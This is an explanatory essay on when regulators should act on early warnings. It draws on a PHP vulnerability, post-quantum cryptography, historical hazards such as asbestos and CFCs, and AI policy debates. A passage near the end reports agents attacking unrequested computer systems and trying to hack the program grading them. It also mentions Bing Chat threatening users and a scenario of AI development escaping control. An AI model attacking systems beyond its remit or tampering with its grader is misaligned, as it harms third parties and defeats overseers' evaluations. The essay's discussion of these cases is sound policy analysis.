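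In 2024, a developer noticed the first signs of a flaw in PHP. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that nobody then knew how to exploit it and every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other software. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so the work kept stalling. The foundation, a non-profit that funds PHP's development, calls this "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem, and Calif showed that attackers could exploit it.

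The fix came out 71 days later. In the meantime, the maintainers worked quietly with the largest web hosts so they could update first. The secret got out shortly before the planned date, partly because Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers had already made their first attempts on 17 October.

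Many organisations acted before they knew how bad the attacks would be. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, and Japan's banks went offline. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had yet succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Attackers later broke into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of real break-ins.

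Emergency response and containment worked well in the PHP case, because an organisation can take a website offline without understanding the flaw and restore it afterwards. The other means of resilience were weak. Diversity was low because so many websites depend on PHP and nearly every request to them passes through the faulty parts, which also made those parts hard to replace. Only a few developers understood them well enough to help, and they had many other duties.

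In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the emergency was real or the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the absence of mass break-ins, because the response may have prevented them. But closing a website for a day does much less harm than losing control of its server. If a break-in would do 50 times as much harm as the closure, closing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points. Luck also played a part. Whittaker, who had expected a wave of attacks, points out that these flaws were hard to exploit and that the next ones may be easier.

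The episode partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan, since defenders with AI tools found the danger before most attackers did. But it also weakens one of their arguments. They note that automated tools have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and question whether AI adds enough to justify unusual restrictions. Those older tools were freely available, yet nobody had demonstrated a working attack until researchers used AI.

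### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, so organisations are replacing it with post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand such machines. Two of the main new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on mathematical problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on some of these problems, found by one of its AI models.

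In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, advised organisations to keep moving to the new lattice-based standards. Anthropic's attack on those standards needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. A much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old systems. Pausing would therefore have kept organisations on the weaker option because of a distant problem with the stronger one.

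The panel also expected the attack to improve, so it recommended preparing for the new standards to fail. It encouraged hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematics. If an attacker has to break both schemes, and each has an independent 5% chance of failing within ten years, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If both relied on the same kind of lattice, a single discovery might break them together, and the chance could be close to 5%. It also recommended designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme, and asked standards bodies to approve more varied designs "even at some cost in efficiency".

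Within days there was another reason to keep moving. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up the change (Shao, 2026, *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) revealed that their researchers had found separate weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today, which the new standards do not share. The two companies had planned to finish replacing their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. An organisation that had paused because of the lattice results would have relied for longer on cryptography with weaknesses it did not know about.

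However, replacing an encryption scheme protects only future messages. If someone has recorded messages encrypted with the old scheme and later learns to read them, nobody can make them secret again.

### Who pays for preparation

Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience partly because it does not impose costs on AI companies. But someone has to pay for it, possibly those who gain nothing from the technology, such as a school that has to hire a security expert because criminals have better AI. Suppose that in the two-period example, preparation costs 3 and halves the possible loss. Deploying now is then worth 10 in total, compared with 9 from holding back. But if one company receives all the benefits, it gains an expected 19, while the public pays 3 for the preparation and bears an expected 6 in damage.

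PHP has a similar problem. Its users include some of the world's richest companies, but Whittaker describes its maintainers as massively underfunded. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation now wants the companies that run on PHP to pay for its security. For AI, a government could charge developers a fee and spend it on defences for hospitals, schools and small agencies. A fee that rose with a model's danger would also give developers a reason to build safer models.

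### Measuring readiness

A regulator who wants to rely on society's resilience needs to know how resilient it is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure this. Researchers would first define the outcome they care about, such as how well a society would cope with certain shocks from AI, and identify the capacities that should influence it. They would then design a way to measure those capacities. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the method to companies' contributions and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

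Researchers have to imagine how a shock might come about to decide what to measure, so a good score may mean only that a society is ready for the shocks they imagined. General measures are still useful. In 2025, anyone could have counted the developers able to repair the core of the PHP language and seen that there were too few, even though the danger from a PHP attack that nobody had worked out could not be measured. Governments can also run drills without telling staff the scenario in advance, and time how long staff take to find the problem and agree on a response.

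### When resilience only buys time

A limit on a technology gives people time to prepare, but that time helps only if they can finish preparing. PHP again gives a rough idea of how hard that is. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get the fix. Those that did get it still needed another update in November, when the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete PHP2Shell repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

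Suppose that half of all vulnerable servers will never get a fix, and that administrators repair a fifth of the remaining fixable ones each month. Then 63% of the servers are still exposed after six months, 53% after a year and 50% after two years. Extending the time that attackers lack an AI model that can exploit the flaw from six months to a year would protect about another 10% of the servers, and extending it to two years would protect only 3% more.

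At that point a longer delay achieves very little unless somebody changes how the work is done. Without a change, half the servers would be as vulnerable when the limit ended as when it began. One change might be for hosting companies to disconnect servers that nobody maintains, which could reduce the remaining exposure enough for a government to let the model spread and deal with the occasional break-in.

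## What past technologies show about acting late and acting early

The European Environment Agency has compiled the best-known collection of cases in which governments restricted a dangerous product or activity too late, and critics of regulation have compiled lists of the opposite mistake. None of these collections is a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often each mistake occurs.

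### How the agency chose its cases

For its 2001 report, the European Environment Agency chose 14 well-known hazards, including asbestos, CFCs and overfishing, whose damage is now understood well enough to judge how governments dealt with it. Each case study had to cover when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did about it, what this cost and who bore the cost, and what lessons follow.

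Many of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer. Participants know the details better than outsiders, but they also have reason to think their own warnings deserved a faster response. The second report, in 2013, added about 20 cases, including some on technologies whose harms were still disputed, such as mobile phones. This time the agency gave authors seven questions and had other experts review the chapters.

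All 14 of the original cases were false negatives. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but found none suitable. They mentioned preparations for the "millennium bug" in computers as a possible example.

### Asbestos

*Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg's chapter of the 2001 report, dates the first warning to 1898, 19 years after large-scale mining began in Canada. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. The doctor added that factories were now taking more care with dust, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial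 disease.

Insurance companies acted before governments did. By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The British government did not commission a proper health study until the late 1920s. The study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years.

Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions in the next 37 years. Insulation workers, who faced even greater danger than factory workers, had no protection. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study that the directors of one factory had tried to suppress. It showed that the factory's long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also caused mesothelioma,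 a cancer that can result from only a few months of exposure. Britain adopted a ban on all asbestos in 1998.

Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the following 35 years. At €1 million per life, the upper figure comes to €400 billion. That is the cost of all the deaths, including those an earlier ban would not have prevented. A Dutch study came closer to measuring the effect of delay. It estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have prevented 34,000 of 52,600 expected cases and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders. The study was done for Greenpeace, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But mesothelioma takes about 40 years to appear, so much of the later illness plausibly came from exposure after 1965.

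The long delay before illness also made it hard to prove that current conditions were dangerous. Factories kept getting cleaner, and at every stage somebody argued that the remaining dust was harmless. If a cancer takes 25 years to appear, a study in 1955 can show only what the dust of 1930 did. Nobody could measure the effects of the dust of 1955 until about 1980, and by then the factories would have changed again. A regulator who insists on evidence about present conditions before acting will therefore act about 25 years late.

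This history does not show that governments should have banned asbestos in 1898. Asbestos protected people from fire, and good substitutes for most uses became available only later, although some American oil refineries were using mineral wool by the 1940s. Inspectors could have immediately required better ventilation and started recording which workers fell ill. Both were technically possible and would have been useful even if the danger had turned out to be small. A ban became much easier to justify in the 1960s, when the evidence on cancer was strong and alternatives were spreading.

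Canada challenged France's 1997 asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. The 2001 appeal ruling allowed governments to base health measures on the opinion of a respected minority of scientists.

### CFCs

The longest delay with CFCs came before the first warning, which the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published in 1974. Governments then responded quite quickly. The United States decided in 1977 to ban CFCs in most aerosol sprays, and the ban took effect in 1978. Times Higher Education's *A warm weather warning* lists similar bans agreed by Canada, Sweden and Norway. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so the bans were a precaution against a danger predicted only by calculations. They were also fairly cheap, because manufacturers could use other propellants or pump sprays. The European Community settled for a voluntary agreement to limit production in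 1979, according to a chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*.

Progress then stalled. Companies lobbied against further limits, the Reagan administration disliked environmental regulation, and scientists kept revising their forecasts. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it expected 2% to 4%. A regulator who followed the latest estimate would have had good reason to worry less in 1984. Farman's team reported the hole over Antarctica the next year.

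In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty provided for regular reviews of the evidence, and governments used them to tighten it. In 1990 they agreed to end production. Mégie (2006) pointed out that concern about the ozone layer went back to the early 1970s, but international rules came only in the mid-1980s.

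CHE cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 to protect the ozone layer prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the same slides value the climate benefit at €2,150 billion over two decades, using a price of €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. According to the European Commission, ozone depletion has stopped and the layer has begun to recover. But the action came too late to prevent all the damage. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next 50 years.

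| | Asbestos in Britain | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale production begins** | 1879 (mining in Canada) | 1930s |
| **First credible warning** | 1898 | 1974 |
| **First restriction** | 1931, poorly enforced | 1978, on aerosol sprays in a few countries |
| **Decision to end use** | 1998 | 1990 |
| **Time from warning to that decision** | 100 years | 16 years |

A lower evidence threshold would have helped greatly with asbestos, because officials had evidence of harm and did not act on it. It would have made no difference to CFCs before 1974, when there was no such evidence.

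### Alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the most systematic search for the opposite mistake. The search, which included a literature review and interviews with experts, found 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. A few authors critical of regulation supplied most of them. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner) presented the results in more detail for the 2013 report.

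A case counted as a genuine false positive only if authorities had acted against a suspected danger, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% to 95%) that the danger did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions, and all four were American.

| Case | What the authorities did | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| **Southern corn leaf blight** | Called for more corn planting in 1971, expecting the disease to ruin much of the crop | The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before |
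| **Swine flu** | Set out to vaccinate the whole population in 1976 | There was no epidemic |
| **Saccharin** | Required a warning label in 1977 because the sweetener caused cancer in rats | It does not appear to affect humans in the same way |
| **Food irradiation** | Withdrew approval for irradiated bacon in 1968 and gave no new approvals until the 1980s | Irradiated food is safe to eat |

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In most of the rest, either no government had imposed a rule or critics had looked at only one of several dangers. The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, for example, did not count as a false alarm because health agencies kept recommending it. Vaccination rates in Britain fell anyway, so the review leaves out some of the damage that false alarms do.

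Hansen and Tickner go too far in concluding that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that their review labelled many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Such criteria could explain why the review found so few false alarms.

The share of false alarms also depends heavily on the unsettled cases. If roughly 29 cases were real, 29 unsettled and four false, then false alarms made up about 12% of the settled ones. If half of the unsettled cases proved harmless and the other half real, the share would rise to about 30%. Neither figure is the error rate of precaution in general, because the 88 cases are a list of complaints, not a sample of precautionary measures.

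#### Was the swine flu decision a mistake?

A precaution that proves unnecessary can still have been a sensible decision. In early 1976, a new strain of flu that resembled the deadly virus of 1918 infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey. The US government set aside $135 million for vaccines. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If mass vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. Experts at the time had reason to think the chance was higher.

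One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested instead making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed the idea. By December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme. It later paid $83 million in compensation.

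Storing the vaccine would have kept open the choice of whether to use it. Vaccination can't be undone, so holding back had a positive quasi-option value. Whether that value outweighed the danger of a late start depends on how fast the virus would have spread and how quickly health workers could have given 200 million injections.

### Japan's nuclear shutdown

Precaution did more measurable harm in Japan. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, the country's other reactors stopped operating, utilities burned more fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that people used less energy because of the higher prices, and that this increased deaths in very cold weather.

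The first version of *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in just the 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. Hardly anyone has died from the accident's radiation, although the stress and disruption of the evacuation killed more than a thousand people.

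The estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make the shutdown look worse, and any second accident the shutdown prevented, which would make it look better. If a second accident would have killed 10,000 people, the shutdown would have had to lower the probability of one by 46 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused. A reduction that large is hard to believe, even for a country with frequent earthquakes.

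The government could have prevented some of these deaths without restarting any reactors by subsidising heating in winter. The shutdown also differed from a limit on a new technology. Japan had depended on nuclear power for decades, so closing the plants suddenly was much more disruptive than not building them would have been.

### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a genetically modified crop that contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization has estimated that a lack of this vitamin blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children every year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. The plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced the first version of the rice in 2000. No country approved it for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021, and a Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024.

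In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life over about a decade in India alone. Critics dispute their assumption that an effective variety could have been in use since the early 2000s. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use. A version from 2005 had up to 23 times as much, but breeders had trouble transferring the trait into local varieties without losing yield. Activists destroyed a trial plot in 2013, which got a lot of attention, but the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that poor yields had held the crop back more than activists had.

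Potrykus blames regulation for the delay, and the technical problems do not fully refute this. Testing each genetic modification for approval was so expensive that developers had to choose one early and stay with it, instead of trying many in the field and keeping the best. So regulation could have caused some of the technical delay too, though nobody has shown that it caused all of it. If rules and opposition accounted for three of every ten years of delay, India would have lost about 420,000 years of healthy life because of them, on Wesseler and Zilberman's figures. That would still be a terrible loss from restricting a crop in which regulators in several countries have found no safety problem.

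The benefit of Golden Rice also depends on what else people do about vitamin A deficiency. In the Philippines, the share of young children with too little vitamin A fell from about 40% in 2003 to about 15% in 2008, without any Golden Rice. Vitamin capsules were one of the main measures against the deficiency.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering in the laboratory went much more smoothly. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

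The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated danger. Low-risk work needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier work also needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into formal guidelines in 1976.

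Researchers in a high-security laboratory then tested the fears by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other studies found that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium could barely survive in the human gut. The institutes relaxed the guidelines substantially in 1979 and again over the next few years, until most experiments needed no special approval. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

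The strict pause lasted only about seven months, so even if it was unnecessary, it did little harm. Some participants later regretted it. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm had been unjustified. But the people who imposed the restriction could not have known that, and they had designed it so that researchers could find out whether they were wrong.

Three things made the restriction easy to lift. The scientists who had called for it also wanted to do the experiments, so many people were pressing to end it. Containment let them learn from experiments without exposing the public. And the main fear was about what a bacterium does inside an animal, which scientists could test in a laboratory. Golden Rice had none of these advantages. Its opponents did not want it grown, and they worried about effects on farming and corporate power that no feeding trial could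 settle.

Asilomar is weaker evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The people who decided how much containment was enough had careers that depended on the answer, and they left biological weapons largely off the agenda. The same interests that led them to end the pause quickly might have led them to end it too soon if the engineered bacteria had been dangerous.

### Europe and the United States

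Individual cases can support almost any view of whether Europe is more cautious than the United States, as people often say it is. Europe was stricter about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef. But the European Environment Agency notes that the United States banned CFC aerosols several years before most of Europe, and that in the 1970s it stopped farmers from using the hormone DES to fatten cattle, before the European ban in 1987.

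For a 2005 paper, *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, the economist James Hammitt and their colleagues compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks and drew 100 at random, to avoid picking cases that suited a conclusion. They judged which side regulated each risk more strictly in each year from 1970 to 2004. On average, they found no significant difference over the period. Europe had become slightly stricter relative to the United States since about 1990, but the balance did not change for most of the risks. In a 2011 book, *The Reality of Precaution*, Wiener and his co-authors concluded that each side was precautionary about some dangers and relaxed about others.

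This is good evidence against the idea of two opposite regulatory cultures. It doesn't show which strategy works better, because the researchers recorded how strict the rules were but not their effects. A simple average also gives a minor workplace hazard as much weight as climate change.

The effects of acting early or late are easier to see when two countries treated the same product differently. American regulators refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative, in 1960 and 1961 because they found the safety data inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but in only 17 known cases in the United States, where some doctors had received samples. The same strictness left American doctors in the 1970s with fewer beta blockers than British doctors had. These drugs can prevent deaths after a heart attack, and without Britain for comparison, the lost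 benefits might have gone unnoticed.

### Warnings that came to nothing

The agency's cases show that heeding an early warning would often have saved many lives, but they don't show how many other warnings were wrong, and that number could change the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 products attract a credible early warning and 100 of them are harmful. A historian who studies only those 100 will find that regulators should have acted every time. But regulators who acted on every warning would also have restricted 900 harmless products. Acting on every warning is worthwhile only if the average harm prevented by restricting a harmful product is more than nine times the average harm done by restricting a harmless one. Requiring ventilation to control asbestos dust in 1898 would probably have met that condition easily, but banning a useful medicine might not.

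Hindsight also makes warnings that proved correct look clearer than they were. Deane's report on asbestos was one of many on dusty trades, and busy officials could not tell which would matter most. The agency asked its authors to judge decisions by "the spirit of the times", but nobody who knows the outcome can entirely ignore it.

Successful precaution also leaves little evidence of its benefits. In 1854 the physician John Snow persuaded officials in London to remove the handle of a water pump he suspected of spreading cholera. Most experts rejected his theory, and 30 years passed before Robert Koch announced the discovery of the bacterium. Snow was right, and removing the handle only inconvenienced people. But the outbreak was already declining, so we can't say how many lives the removal saved.

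The record also cannot include any disaster that nobody survived. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in 1995 that bromine destroys ozone much more effectively than chlorine does. He thought that if the chemical industry had based its products on bromine instead, the world could have had a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for. Past recoveries may therefore be partly due to luck.

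Most of these hazards were also substances that harmed people in the same way for decades. A new digital product may cause harm within days, and its maker may be able to correct it overnight, which favours waiting. But it can also spread much faster than asbestos did. The Dutch could have prevented almost two-thirds of their expected asbestos cases by acting in 1965, which was 67 years after the first warning, because so much of the exposure was still to come. If a product reaches nearly everyone within two years and does lasting damage soon after people start using it, a ban in the third year would protect almost nobody.

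## How much evidence should trigger action on AI

Unlike historians of asbestos, regulators of AI have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on without knowing which early warnings are right. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons. No AI model had caused a catastrophe of this kind, and Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

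*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats these objections as part of a wider call for "evidence-based AI policy". Most supporters of that call want compelling evidence before governments adopt rules that would be hard to reverse, though they disagree about much else.

### Waiting for evidence of harm

In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an engineer who writes as prof serious accepts strict rules against failures that have a credible technical basis. The engineer objects to rules based on guesses about what AI might one day do, because such rules can entrench a guess before anyone understands the danger. For example, if a government required a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, companies would build their software around the approval step and might keep that design for years after the government repealed the rule.

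Restrictions can also prevent the experiments that would show whether they are needed, so the uncertainty used to justify them persists. The essay adds that rules may protect established companies from newcomers, and that passing them gives politicians false comfort while ordinary problems go unnoticed.

Prof serious proposes an observatory instead of early rules. It would study how people use AI, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and have direct access to authorities that could quickly order changes or restrict a particular use.

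The argument about blocked experiments is a good objection to banning technologies that people can understand only by using them. It has little force against a duty to report accidents, which leaves the technology in use. The observatory would also need access to companies' data and a regulator with powers to act, so even this version of wait-and-see requires a legislature to grant both before anyone has shown serious harm.

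Near misses can also justify action, and AI has already had at least one, according to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that an equally disobedient swarm with greater abilities could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. Although this forecast is speculative, the incident did happen, and anyone who takes near misses seriously should want at least some response to it.

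Others set the threshold higher. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour resilience, have argued that there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They may be right about the data, but the lack of a probability is no more a reason to allow something than to forbid it. A practical problem with Casado's condition is that AI companies hold much of the information needed to meet it.

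### Policy that produces evidence

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors tried to solve that problem. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* accepted a high evidence threshold for "highly committal" policies and proposed four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones are too vague to tell when researchers have reached them. They also point out that five of the 17 authors had ties to companies, including Meta, that the paper did not list. Business ties don't make an argument wrong, but the paper should have disclosed them.

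Bommasani's later work puts more weight on producing evidence. In September 2024, the month of his veto, Newsom commissioned the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report takes no position on any particular bill, but it rejects the idea that policymakers should count only harms that have already happened. Evidence can also come from simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave and comparisons with other technologies. The report notes that people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great harm.

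The comparison with nuclear weapons makes the principle clear, but physicists could calculate what a bomb would do because they understood the chain reaction. Researchers have no comparable theory of when people would lose control of an AI system, so a simulation of that danger deserves less confidence.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend policies that would improve the evidence:

- Developers would publish more about their training data, safety practices and tests.
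- Outside researchers could examine models without fear of being sued.
- Employees who report dangers would have legal protection.
- Companies and users would report harms after release, much as doctors report the side effects of drugs.

Between its draft in March 2025 and its final version in June, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy found growing evidence that AI could help novices with biological and other weapons. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. Experts still disagreed about what such results meant. Some thought society-wide harm was decades away, and others thought it could come within months.

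### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that requiring strong evidence before acting leads governments to neglect certain dangers, because the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can quickly check whether a model makes openly racist statements, but it is much harder to find out how millions of conversations with it affect society.

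A good record can mislead people too. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record made it easier to disregard engineers' warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely.

Companies can exploit a demand for more evidence. In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues set both quotations beside Lofgren's letter about SB 1047 and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J.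 Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who had helped the company delay regulation and later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The history shows that people can misuse a reasonable-sounding request for more evidence, but not that everyone who makes it is stalling. By 1965 the evidence on smoking was already strong, so asking for more was an excuse. For some AI dangers, such as loss of control, strong evidence is lacking. Tobacco companies also denied what their own scientists had found, whereas the heads of several AI companies have publicly warned about their products. Bommasani and colleagues also use the tobacco and oil industries as examples, but say they don't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

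The comparison with tobacco and oil companies is more convincing as an argument about who holds the evidence. Those companies knew more about the dangers of their products than the public did, and AI companies do too. Even if a chief executive's warnings are sincere, outsiders still need data they can check.

### Rules that ask for information

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on a food ingredient limits what manufacturers may sell. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, as a labelling rule requires manufacturers to print nutrition facts on the packet. Poor understanding of a technology can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they help people understand the technology.

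A rough calculation shows why the two kinds of rule should require different amounts of evidence. Suppose a type of AI would do 1,000 units of damage if it proved dangerous, and governments could choose among three measures.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the damage it would prevent | Worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Tests and safeguards | 20 | 40% | 5% |
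| A halt | 300 | 90% | 33% |

Someone who puts the chance of danger at 10% should support the first two measures and oppose the halt. A halt is better than doing nothing if the chance of danger is above 33%, but it is better than safeguards only if the chance is above 56%. Whether there is "enough evidence to regulate AI" therefore depends on the regulation.

The thresholds also depend on how bad the damage would be. If the damage were 10,000 units, all three percentages in the table would be a tenth as large. Two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about a halt because one of them has a worse disaster in mind.

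Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation. The goals include government AI institutes, a public register of the most advanced models, risk assessments by companies and outsiders, security measures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they checked how many of these goals each of seven jurisdictions had achieved. They left out measures that governments had only proposed.

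| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Goals partly met |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 |
| China | 3 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |
| United States | 1 | 0 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 |

Canada, Britain and the United States each achieved only one goal, having a government AI institute. A bill in Brazil would have met three goals in full. No jurisdiction fully required independent risk assessments, and none told courts to compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. The count gives every goal equal weight and measures what is in the law rather than how much anyone has learned from it.

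One objection to these rules is that they would burden developers, and another is that they would lead to stricter rules. On the burden, Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. That is less reassuring for small companies that have promised nothing, which is one reason to apply the rules only to companies above a certain size. Casper and colleagues accept that the information could lead to stricter rules, but only by persuading people that those rules are needed.

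Voluntary disclosure won't replace mandatory disclosure, because companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down. In 1981 Ford lost an appeal over the Pinto's fuel tank partly because internal documents showed it had known of the hazard. Lawyers have since advised businesses to be careful about what engineers put in emails. If every developer has to document risks, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for doing so.

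### If no warning comes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think all these schemes for gathering evidence could fail. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the book's website, they argue that AI development may get out of control once AI can automate all AI research. This could happen quietly inside a company, without any earlier accident to alert the public.

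They compare AI to primate brains. A chimpanzee's brain is similar to a human's but about a quarter of the size. Someone who looked only at the brains would have had trouble predicting that only humans would walk on the Moon. Developers can't reliably predict the abilities of their next model either. They argue that humanity is therefore like someone running towards a cliff in fog, and has to stop before it is certain where the edge is.

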